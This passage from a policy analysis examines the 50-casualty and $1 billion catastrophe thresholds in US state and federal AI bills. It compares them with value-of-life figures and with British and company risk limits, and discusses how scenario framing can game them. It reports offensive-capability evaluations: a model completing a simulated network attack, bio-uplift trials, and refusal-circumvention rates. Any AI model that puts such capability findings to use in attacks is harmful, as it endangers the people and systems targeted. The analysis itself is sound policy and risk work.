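New York, Illinois and the drafters of the federal FRONTIER Act then used California's figures. One group probably negotiated the number and the others copied it, for the good reason that companies prefer one definition to four. The shared threshold is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

### The implied price of a casualty

The record gives no reason for the figures, so one test is whether they are consistent with each other. If 50 casualties are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each casualty is worth $20 million. With the earlier figure of 100 casualties, each was worth $10 million.

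US agencies have a standard figure for this kind of comparison, called the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation set at $13.7 million for 2024. Economists derive it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, so it isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

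At that rate, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths. The old casualty threshold of 100 was somewhat higher than that and the new one of 50 is somewhat lower, but both are within a factor of 1.5. The dollar and casualty thresholds are therefore fairly consistent if only deaths are counted, whether or not this was intended. The new threshold implies a higher value of $20 million per death, which one could defend on the ground that many people regard 50 deaths in one disaster as worse than 50 separate deaths.

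The casualty and dollar thresholds don't match for injuries, because the statutes count a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation values injuries as fractions of a death, using a six-level medical scale. A "serious" injury is valued at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million, and a "critical" injury, two levels higher, at 59.3%. At that rate, about 700 serious injuries would equal $1 billion, but 51 are enough to meet the casualty threshold. A court might not use the department's category, but no plausible definition would make the average serious injury as bad as a death.

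Some legislators may not have noticed this. *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), a summary for senators considering the final bill, describes catastrophic risks as events causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". A senator who relied on it would have thought the bill was much narrower than it is.

The casualty and damage tests also don't combine, so a more harmful event can miss the threshold while a less harmful one meets it. Suppose one cyberattack kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property, while another seriously injures 51 people and destroys nothing. At the department's rates, the first does about 20 times as much harm as the second (about $1.45 billion compared with $73 million), but only the second meets the threshold.

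Legislators never claimed that 50 casualties and $1 billion were equivalent, and they could say they wanted two separate tests. Keeping the tests separate is reasonable, because combining them would require the law to put a dollar value on a life, which few politicians would want to vote for. But this doesn't explain why the casualty test counts deaths and injuries equally. A law could weight them differently without using dollar values, for example by counting ten serious injuries as one death.

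Rising prices and incomes will change how the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion compare. The department raises its value of a statistical life as both grow, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $13.7 million for 2024. If the value keeps rising at that pace, it will reach $20 million in about 2035. Fifty deaths would then be valued at $1 billion, and after that the damage test would be the easier one to meet. SB 53's $1 billion is fixed, although Wiener had told the June 2024 hearing that SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs "goes up by inflation".

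### Other ways of measuring severity

Safety agencies and AI companies have their own thresholds for very bad outcomes. To define "severe harm", the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument looked at a definition from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the authority treats harm as severe if a single incident causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or billions of pounds of economic impact. The reviewers also knew of New York's figure of 50, but chose 100 deaths, along with $1 billion of losses. They did not explain why they preferred the higher casualty figure.

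The authority's scale has several levels, including "severe", so an assessor can distinguish a harm that would kill 150 people from one that would kill 15,000. The American laws set only one threshold, and a company has no legal duty to say how far a catastrophic risk exceeds it.

The reviewers also described two software failures that help show how large the dollar figure is. In 2012 a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of mistaken orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. That is below even SB 1047's threshold. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more of losses in the UK alone. Much of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage, so the failure might not have met the $1 billion threshold.

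Google DeepMind has declined to set a figure. It regards harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, as not severe and a permanent catastrophe for humanity as clearly severe, and it leaves society to decide where to draw the line in between. This is a good argument for having legislators choose the number. It also suggests they could check their choice by looking at how often harms of that size already happen.

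The state laws' threshold for deaths does well by that test, because American accidents and attacks that kill more than 50 people are rare. Examples include the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, which killed 60, the 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, which killed 98, and the 2025 air collision over the Potomac River, which killed 67. Incidents that seriously injure more than 50 people are more common. Losses of $1 billion are more common still, at least from weather. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters of that size in the US in 2024. If catastrophes are supposed to be exceptional, the damage threshold looks low compared with the death threshold.

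AI companies have chosen very different thresholds. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's August 2025 framework addressed malicious uses that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures that New York and the July draft of SB 53 used. An attack that killed 500 people would have met xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

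OpenAI's two figures also imply a much higher dollar value per casualty than the state laws do. If the low ends of its ranges are 2,000 people and $200 billion, the value is $100 million, five times as high. Under that definition, a $50 billion cyberattack would fall short of severe harm, although it would cause 50 times the damage that counts as catastrophic under the state laws.

This gap makes the statutory number useful even if 50 isn't exactly right. If legislators had left "catastrophic" undefined, a company could have argued that its own published definition was a reasonable reading, and assessed only harms that cause thousands of deaths. The threshold of 50 rules that out, as would one of 100 or 200.

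### Why severity needs a frequency

The closest match to the American casualty figure comes from British industrial safety. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above one in 5,000 per year. This figure covers only deaths, while the American threshold also includes injuries.

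| Source | People | Money | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage | no figure; the risk must be "material" |
| UK National Protective Security Authority, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | billions of pounds | none in the definition |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | 50 or more deaths | none | intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year |
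| xAI, August 2025 | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion | no figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | no figure |

A criterion for deciding whether a risk is acceptable needs a likelihood as well as a severity figure. Suppose an explosion at either of two chemical plants would kill 60 people. Engineers expect one about once in 200 years at the first plant and about once in a million years at the second. Both plants exceed the severity threshold, so severity alone gives a regulator no reason to treat them differently. Under the British criterion, the expected frequency at the first plant is 25 times the limit, while at the second it is 1/200 of the limit.

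The Health and Safety Executive also explained that it based its criterion on the risks people had been prepared to tolerate around the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, after official inquiries into their safety. Because it gave this reasoning, critics can challenge it, for example by arguing that Canvey Island was a special case or that residents had little choice. They cannot challenge the American figures in the same way because no reasoning is stated for them.

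Before American legislators could borrow the British frequency, they would have to decide what it applied to. The British limit is for one site, and an AI model has no obvious equivalent of a site. If ten companies each ran a risk of one in 5,000 per year, the chance that at least one of them would have an accident of this kind would be about one in 500 per year, or 2% over a decade. If the limit applied to the whole industry, each company's share would be ten times smaller, and someone would have to decide how to divide the limit among them.

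The estimates would also be much weaker, because chemical engineers have decades of records on how often tanks leak and valves fail, while AI developers have nothing similar for catastrophic misuse of their models. Legislators might have found it hard to vote for any stated chance of 50 deaths, however small. These are understandable reasons to leave frequency out of a law that mainly requires companies to disclose what they find. They are less convincing for a law that determines whether a company may release a model, because someone applying it will have to settle on an acceptable probability anyway.

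### Whether the number can be defended anyway

A common reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that every line is arbitrary at its margin. No one can explain why 51 injuries should count when 50 don't, or why a person becomes ready to vote on their 18th birthday. This is correct, but it only answers an objection to the exact number. A critic can accept that some cutoff is necessary and still ask why it is about 50 rather than 10 or 1,000. That question can have an answer, and the British criterion shows what one might look like.

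The lack of a stated reason is unlikely to matter in court. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that legislatures don't have to justify where they draw such lines with evidence, and that reasonable speculation can be enough. Federal agencies, by contrast, generally have to explain the numbers they set. In practice, the missing reason is a problem for later legislators. Someone who proposes changing the figure to 25 or 200 can't show that the change would serve the original purpose better, because nobody wrote that purpose down.

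Another defense is that a shared number allows comparison. When one company uses thousands of casualties and another uses 100, their conclusions that a model is safe mean different things. With a common threshold, readers know that both companies considered harms of the same size, although the companies may still disagree about how likely a harm must be to count as material. This seems to me the best argument for the threshold, but it only supports agreeing on a number, and any number in the same range would do.

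Defenders can also say that legislators can revise the figure, as they did when they halved SB 53's casualty figure in about two months and New York's within nine. But the laws set out no routine for revising it again. California's Department of Technology has to review only the coverage thresholds each year, though the Office of Senate Floor Analyses described the review more loosely, as covering "specified and related definitions". The department could presumably comment on the harm threshold, but it has no duty to.

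The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has the same gap. It would require an Under Secretary of Commerce to review the coverage thresholds (computing, revenue and spending) at least every two years, decide whether to raise them, and publish the reasons. That power doesn't extend to the harm threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so the reviews would never produce a public explanation of those figures.

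Harm thresholds can reasonably be treated differently from computing thresholds. A computing threshold goes out of date as chips and training methods improve, but fifty deaths remain just as serious. The working group was also discussing which models to cover when it advised building in ways to update the numbers or replace the measures entirely. But this argument doesn't extend to the $1 billion threshold, because inflation changes what that sum is worth. The FRONTIER Act's drafters could have let the Under Secretary adjust it for inflation, as they did for revenue and spending.

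Having the same number in several states makes it more useful, but will also make it harder to revise. If California alone moved to 25 people, a company would have to assess risks against two thresholds, and readers could no longer compare reports across states so easily. Each legislature will have a reason to wait for the others, so the number is likely to last a long time despite having no recorded justification.

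## What the line does to a risk estimate

An assessor at an AI company has to compare the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion with what a particular model might do. The assessor could add up all the harm the model is likely to contribute to in a year, or estimate the chance that at least one incident that year will exceed the threshold. These two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The state laws call for something closer to the second measure.

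### Expected harm and exceedance probability

For a single kind of attack, expected harm per year is N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm when it does. If criminals make 1,000 attempts, 5% of them succeed and each success does $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $100 million a year. The assessor repeats this for every way the model could cause harm and adds up the results.

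Exceedance probability is the chance that at least one incident in a given period is worse than the threshold. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the exceedance probability for one year is 1 − exp(−λq), where λ is the average number of incidents per year and q is the share of them above the threshold. Suppose a model contributes to 200 harmful incidents a year, and one in 10,000 is above the threshold. That makes 0.02 incidents above the threshold per year, or one every 50 years on average. The chance of at least one is about 2% in any one year and about 18% over ten years.

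Independence is a strong assumption for AI. If someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, many attackers may use it in the same month. For the same long-run average, such clustering makes it less likely than the formula suggests that a year will have any catastrophe, but more likely that a year with one will have several.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose one model helps criminals break into 1,000 companies a year and destroy $10 million of property each time, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a $20 billion attack on a power grid.

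| | Break-in model | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Property damage per incident | $10 million | $20 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Yearly chance of an incident above $1 billion | none | 0.1% |

The break-in model's expected harm is 500 times the grid model's, but only the grid model can pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws, provided that a 1-in-1,000 chance is "material". Halving the number of break-ins would prevent $5 billion of damage a year but give the developer nothing new to report in its catastrophic risk assessment. Halving the risk of the grid attack would prevent only $10 million of damage a year on average, but it would halve the exceedance probability. This difference in legal treatment comes from the single-incident rule, which legislators may have had good reasons to adopt.

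Exceedance probability also does not reflect how far an incident goes past the threshold. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster gets the same score as an equal chance of a $20 billion one. Regulators in other industries avoid this problem by setting limits at several levels of severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes F/N diagrams, which plot the number of deaths in an accident against how often such accidents happen. A regulator can draw a sloping limit across the diagram, so that accidents killing 1,000 people have to be much rarer than accidents killing ten. On the same diagram, a threshold of 50 deaths with no stated frequency would be a vertical line.

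### Moving the line

When California's legislators cut the casualty threshold in SB 53 from 100 to 50, they raised the probability of exceeding it by an amount that depends on how many incidents fall between 50 and 100 casualties. Each model's expected harm stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

If the share of incidents above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, halving the threshold doubles q from 0.0001 to 0.0002. In the example with 200 incidents a year, the yearly chance of a catastrophe then rises from about 2% to about 4%. If the share is inversely proportional to the square of the size, q quadruples and the chance rises to nearly 8%. For an engineered pandemic, the chance would hardly change, because an outbreak that infected more than 50 people would probably infect more than 100. The lower threshold therefore matters most for mid-sized harms,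 such as a cyberattack on a few hospitals or a chemical release in one building.

An assessor needs to know how often very large incidents happen, which is hard to learn from experience. With 200 incidents a year and q at 0.0001, a company would wait 50 years on average to see one above the threshold. It therefore has to extrapolate from smaller incidents or ask experts, and reasonable people could easily arrive at values of q that differ by a factor of ten. Expected harm is similarly hard to estimate if rare disasters account for most of it, but easier if most of it comes from common events.

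### A published estimate for cyberattacks

Little work on frontier AI compares numerical estimates of harm with the statutory thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) does so for cyberattacks and lists its inputs, so readers can redo the calculation.

They began with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines global spending on cybersecurity with the results of surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the world. The FBI's figure for 2024 was only $16.6 billion, but it covers just the losses that people reported to the bureau.

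The authors then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack in five tiers, from low-skill phishing to operations by states. For each kind, they assumed a number of extra attempts that a powerful model would enable if anyone could use it through a public interface, and a success rate for those attempts. Their reference model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

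| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email scams | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
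| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended targets | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $63 million |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
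| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |

The paper's central estimate is a total of $67.9 billion a year. About 73% of it comes from the first four rows, which cover the two least skilled tiers of attacker. The state-level attacks in the last two rows together add less than $10 million.

The 60% success rate for attacks on large firms comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts. Most of the other inputs are the authors' assumptions, which they say are for illustration and shouldn't guide release decisions. They also chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that low-skill crime dominates partly because of how they divided that total.

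The measured capability has little effect on the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same test in two of ten attempts, and the authors put its total at $55.9 billion. A model that never completed the test would still have a total of $49.9 billion, because the assumptions about phishing, scams and common malware don't depend on the test.

The authors also estimated the success rate for attacks on large firms by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. That gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure from the test. They didn't resolve the conflict and used 60%. With 8.4%, the total would be about $52 billion.

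The $67.9 billion estimate could be too high or too low. The authors assumed that AI gives no help to defenders, although they consider defensive AI most mature against phishing and common malware. If defensive AI canceled out all the added harm from the two lowest tiers, about $18 billion would remain. But the calculation counts only extra attempts, and leaves out any improvement in attacks that would have happened without AI. If the success rate of the 80 million baseline phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

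The paper also calculates how far a company would have to restrict access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. Since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The target is a much easier 7% if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

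The authors estimate that releasing the model's weights would double the harm of public access, and that adding safety filters would cut it by only about 40%. Restricting the model to vetted customers would cut the total to $0.32 billion, but that estimate relies on assumptions about how well vetting works. The authors present the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would have to measure how often false identities pass the checks and how often users get around a model's refusals. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion even with the lowest figure for cybercrime.

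### Applying the statutory line to the same figures

The paper's $67.9 billion is a total for a year, while SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident. The paper notes this mismatch, uses the statutory figure as a rough indication of scale, and doesn't claim that any one attack would reach it.

Their inputs can instead give a rough probability of harm above the threshold. Only two kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and national-scale compromises, cause more than $1 billion of harm on average. Multiplying the extra attempts by the success rates gives 0.0024 extra successes a year for infrastructure attacks and 0.00024 for national-scale compromises. The chance of at least one is therefore about 0.26% a year, or 1 in 380. At that rate, centuries would probably pass before the model enabled an attack above the threshold, even though it adds $67.9 billion of expected harm.

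That probability is very sensitive to the assumption that every successful attack does the average harm for its kind. Attacks through software suppliers do $500 million of harm on average, and the model would add about one success every three years. If one in ten of those did more than $1 billion of harm, the yearly chance of exceeding the threshold would rise from 0.26% to about 3.7%. Calculating expected harm requires only the average, so the authors did not need to estimate how much losses vary, but an assessor applying SB 53 would need that estimate.

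The baseline for large attacks also seems too high. It implies about seven successful attacks a year that each do at least $3 billion of harm, even without AI, but few such attacks are publicly known. This has little effect on the $67.9 billion total but a large effect on a statutory assessment, which counts only the largest attacks. The $500 billion baseline also includes the cost of responding to attacks and defending against them, whereas SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property. The calculation leaves out casualties, though an attack on a hospital or a water system could seriously injure more than 50 people while doing much less than $1 billion of damage.

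The measure also affects how good a safeguard looks. The authors assume that vetting customers would cut use by the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of the public level, but use by states only to 9%, because a state can more easily pose as a legitimate customer. On those assumptions, vetting removes more than 99% of the expected harm but only 91% of the risk from state-level attacks. A company concerned about expected harm could reasonably stop there, while one concerned about the threshold might spend more on detecting front companies.

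### Why biological risk has no number

The authors tried the same method on biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties so they could compare it with the casualty figure in SB 53. They concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support a numerical estimate. They didn't assign values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack, and gave no overall probability of success.

The main problem is the lack of past attacks to learn from. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their modern base rate is estimated to be effectively zero. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed, but nobody can check those estimates against outcomes, as they can for cybercrime, which has millions of victims.

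To estimate the probability of success, the authors divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. They multiply the probabilities of each stage, given success in the earlier ones, to get the probability of the whole attack. A high score on a test of biological knowledge may therefore be weak evidence of the overall risk. If a group already has an 80% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice on planning can raise its overall chance by only a quarter. If it has a 2% chance of formulating the agent correctly, help with formulation could multiply its overall chance by up to 50.

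Existing tests mostly measure the early stages, where models already do very well. The evidence on whole attacks is thinner. In a RAND study, teams using language models of the time produced attack plans not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's later trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just short of the 2.0 Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The company judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

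The physical stages may not remain a bottleneck. The authors cite AI systems that design gene-editing experiments and guide people through laboratory work in real time. They also point out that an attacker may have several ways to acquire or deliver an agent, and that treating these as a single route underestimates the chance of success.

A threshold of 50 casualties simplifies one part of a risk estimate. If an attack would almost certainly injure far more than 50 people, the assessor only needs to estimate how often someone would attempt it and succeed, not whether it would injure 5,000 people or 5 million. But an assessor can't assume that every successful biological attack would meet the threshold. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill.

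The authors focus on attacks much larger than the statutory minimum because AI companies' own thresholds focus on such attacks. A warning level set for those attacks would miss some smaller ones that SB 53 covers. For AI that automates AI research, the authors propose measuring whether progress runs at five times its earlier trend for at least three months, instead of measuring harm. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend.

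### What a number gives a reviewer

Although these estimates are weak, leaving out a harm figure causes problems too. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety argument wrote in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that no outside review is possible without a definition of "severe harm", and they borrowed theirs partly from New York's law. Without a number, a reviewer who describes a plausible $2 billion accident can't say whether it disproves the company's claim, because the company can reply that it meant something worse.

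Most developers' own documents don't supply the missing figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or below on stating measurable danger levels in numbers, such as a test score above which the company must act. None scored above 10% on stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example by requiring that attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed less than 1% of the time.

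None of the 12 expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI received 10% on that criterion for defining severe harm in numbers, but no more because it didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. Copying the state laws' figures into a framework wouldn't supply the missing probability.

The scores measure only what companies promise in writing, so a company with careful internal practices and a brief document would score badly. SaferAI also had to use judgment in scoring, and it helped write one of the frameworks it assessed, that of the Emirati company G42. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's from May 2025, were written well before SB 53 took effect, so the scores can't show whether the law has made companies more precise.

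### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit a company could use to decide whether to release a model. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The American harm threshold is only half of a risk threshold by this definition, because it specifies a severity but not a likelihood.

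Some argue that risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger risk from the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has the results, that whatever it found is acceptable.

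The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to study, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

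They therefore recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and basing release decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a model in a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. If experts expect two groups a year to try, each group's chance of success has to stay below 1 in 20,000. The company then works out how much help from a model would push a group above that chance, and designs a test for whether a model can give that much help. If a new model can, the company has to add safeguards. It doesn't have to re-estimate the probability of an attack for each release.

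A skeptic could object that this only moves the uncertainty to an earlier stage. If the estimate that two groups a year will try is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place too. Koessler and colleagues partly accept this. They say that risk estimates, along with expert judgment and established principles of safe design, should inform where a company sets its capability thresholds, but that the estimates should not determine it. Their approach at least puts the assumptions in writing, where other people can challenge them. They would also give risk estimates a direct but limited role in release decisions. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to do more testing, but would not automatically block the release.

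Setting the probability would be difficult even with good estimates. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents that kill 1,000 people, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable under British limits for transporting dangerous substances. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the equivalent figure is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The right figure also depends on how many hazards it covers. American regulators once limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A legislator adding a probability to "catastrophic risk" would have to decide whether it applied to each kind of attack or to all of them together.

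Later work has made only modest progress on choosing such limits. In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to start developing standard levels of AI risk, and concluded that a complete standard would need more work. Two months later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

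*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds. Some companies link these thresholds to descriptions of possible disasters, but often without considering how likely the disasters are or how many attackers might want to cause them. This makes it harder to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. The paper lists connecting capability thresholds to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

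*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows the advice of Koessler and colleagues. Despite its work on expected harm, it proposes a capability threshold for cyber risk, under which a company should add safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step network attack at all. According to the paper, this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures were wrong, because no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

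They also tried to keep the trigger from depending on one lucky run by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one lucky run is enough to put the lower end above zero. The trigger also has to specify how much computing power the model may use during the test, because a model that fails every attempt with a small amount might succeed with more.

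## How the description of a scenario decides whether it counts

Before estimating the chance of an incident above 50 casualties or $1 billion, an assessor needs a description of who attacks whom, over what period, with how much help from the model, and what the attacker could have done without it. The state laws leave these choices, known as scenario framing, mostly to the developer. A company that dislikes the result of an assessment can therefore sometimes change the description instead of improving its safeguards, which is the basis for the charge that harm thresholds can be gamed.

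### One campaign or 400 attacks

Whether a scenario crosses a $1 billion harm threshold can depend on whether it is described as one incident or many. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into 400 companies, lock their files and demand money to unlock them, costing each company $5 million. If the whole campaign is one incident, the loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if each break-in is a separate incident, the largest loss is only 0.5% of the threshold, and the developer has no catastrophic risk to report.

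A company could also divide the campaign by method or by date. Perhaps the agent got into 250 of the firms through a flaw in payroll software they all used, and into the other 150 by guessing passwords. Grouping the attacks by method gives one incident of $1.25 billion, which is above the threshold, and another of $750 million, which isn't. Or perhaps the group paused for a month halfway through, so a company could describe two waves of 200 firms. Neither wave would meet the threshold, because each would cost exactly $1 billion and the statutes require more than that.

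Whether the campaign counts also depends on how each firm's $5 million loss is described. If each firm paid $2 million in ransom and lost $3 million of business while its systems were down, a company could argue that only the ransom was a loss of property. The total would then be $800 million, which is below the threshold even if the campaign is treated as a single incident.

An honest assessor could defend any of these readings. Insurers have litigated the same problem. After two planes destroyed the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder, Larry Silverstein, argued that there had been two "occurrences", which would have doubled an insurance limit of about $3.5 billion. Courts found one occurrence for the insurers whose policy form grouped losses from a series of similar causes. For nine insurers whose form left the word undefined, a jury found two. SB 53 also leaves "incident" undefined.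 Legislators cut "course of conduct" wording from the bill that would probably have made the extortion campaign a single event.

The choice of boundary can also put a risk over the threshold. Someone who wanted stricter treatment of a model could count a year of scams by unrelated gangs as one incident because the gangs all used that model. This reading seems weaker than counting one gang's campaign as one incident, but nothing in the text expressly rules it out.

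### What the model added, and compared with what

A company that never considers the extortion campaign doesn't have to decide how to count it. Gluck notes that neither California's act nor New York's explicitly requires any specific test. A developer could study pathogens and attacks on power grids in detail and leave out extortion of mid-sized firms, perhaps only because it was short of staff. The published summary would show the scenarios the company assessed, but not necessarily the ones it considered and dropped.

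The exclusion for public information gives the assessor another choice about how to describe a scenario. Suppose a model helps a user make a toxin. The company could describe the help as a dozen facts, each found in some textbook, and conclude that the exclusion applies. It could also describe the help as a plan, found in no textbook, that puts those facts in order, adapts them to the user's equipment and explains why the last attempt failed. The exclusion requires the public version to be in "a substantially similar form", which favors the second description, but the statute gives no test of similarity.

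Under California's exclusion, only sources other than foundation models count, so a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, keeps that wording in its exclusion but not in its list of model behaviors, where the weapons entry covers "assistance that is not publicly available". A developer could argue that assistance is publicly available once anyone can download an open model that provides it. If a court accepted this, the release of one dangerous open model would let every other company drop that weapons risk from its assessment. The drafters could prevent this by repeating the wording about foundation models in the weapons entry.

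Companies can also describe the same contribution in ways that sound more or less material. If a group of attackers has a 2% chance of success without a model and a 3% chance with it, the model adds one percentage point, raises the chance by half, and accounts for a third of the successes that would occur with its help. A company that wanted to call the contribution immaterial would presumably cite the one percentage point.

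Attackers can make each model's contribution look even smaller by dividing the work. They might use one company's model to pick victims, another's to write emails and a third's to write malicious code. Each developer could describe its part as minor, even if the attack needed all three. The statutes apply to each developer's contribution separately and have no rule for adding the contributions up.

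The list covers cyberattacks and extortion only when no human meaningfully oversees the model, and the state laws don't specify whose oversight matters. If a criminal approves every ransom demand in the extortion campaign, the $2 billion might not count. This is strange, because a criminal who checks the agent's work might well make the campaign more damaging. A company that assesses only the supervised version of the attack would find no catastrophic risk, even if the autonomous version posed a large one.

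### Typical losses and bad cases

An assessor who has settled all of this still has to decide whether to report a central estimate of the harm or a bad case. Cryptocurrency thefts show how far apart the two can be. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the blockchain security firm Chainalysis, the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The 2026 average is less than a fifth of the threshold, but hackers took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026.

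Reporting a bad case is better than reporting only the typical theft, because the statutes concern losses above $1 billion. The bad case needs a probability too, since almost any kind of attack has some imaginable version that costs $1 billion.

The total loss from an incident depends heavily on which attacks are counted as part of it. In the same figures, Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion of losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. One government's hackers stole most or all of it, over several years, for similar purposes. Few people would call these hacks a single incident, but the arguments for doing so resemble those for treating the 400 extortion attacks as one.

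### The Binance theft

The Binance theft involved a loss far above the threshold and a company's own AI tool. In its first account, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance suspected that an engineer's compromised laptop had given the attacker access to a system that could submit withdrawals. It estimated the impact at about $6.3 billion, of which about $3 billion had already been frozen. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor.

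A fuller account followed on November 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that on October 20 the attacker used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

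The amount stolen is easily large enough to meet the threshold. Cryptocurrency is presumably intangible property, which the statutes cover, and subtracting the frozen $3 billion would still leave more than three times the required amount. Binance promised to cover all the losses, but that wouldn't reduce the total, only change who bears it. The theft would also be hard to describe as many small incidents, which a company could do with the extortion campaign.

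It is less clear whether a frontier model was involved. A company's internal AI tool might run on the company's own small model or on a leading commercial one. The statutes could apply only if the model was a frontier model, and the duties would then fall on its developer, not on Binance as a customer.

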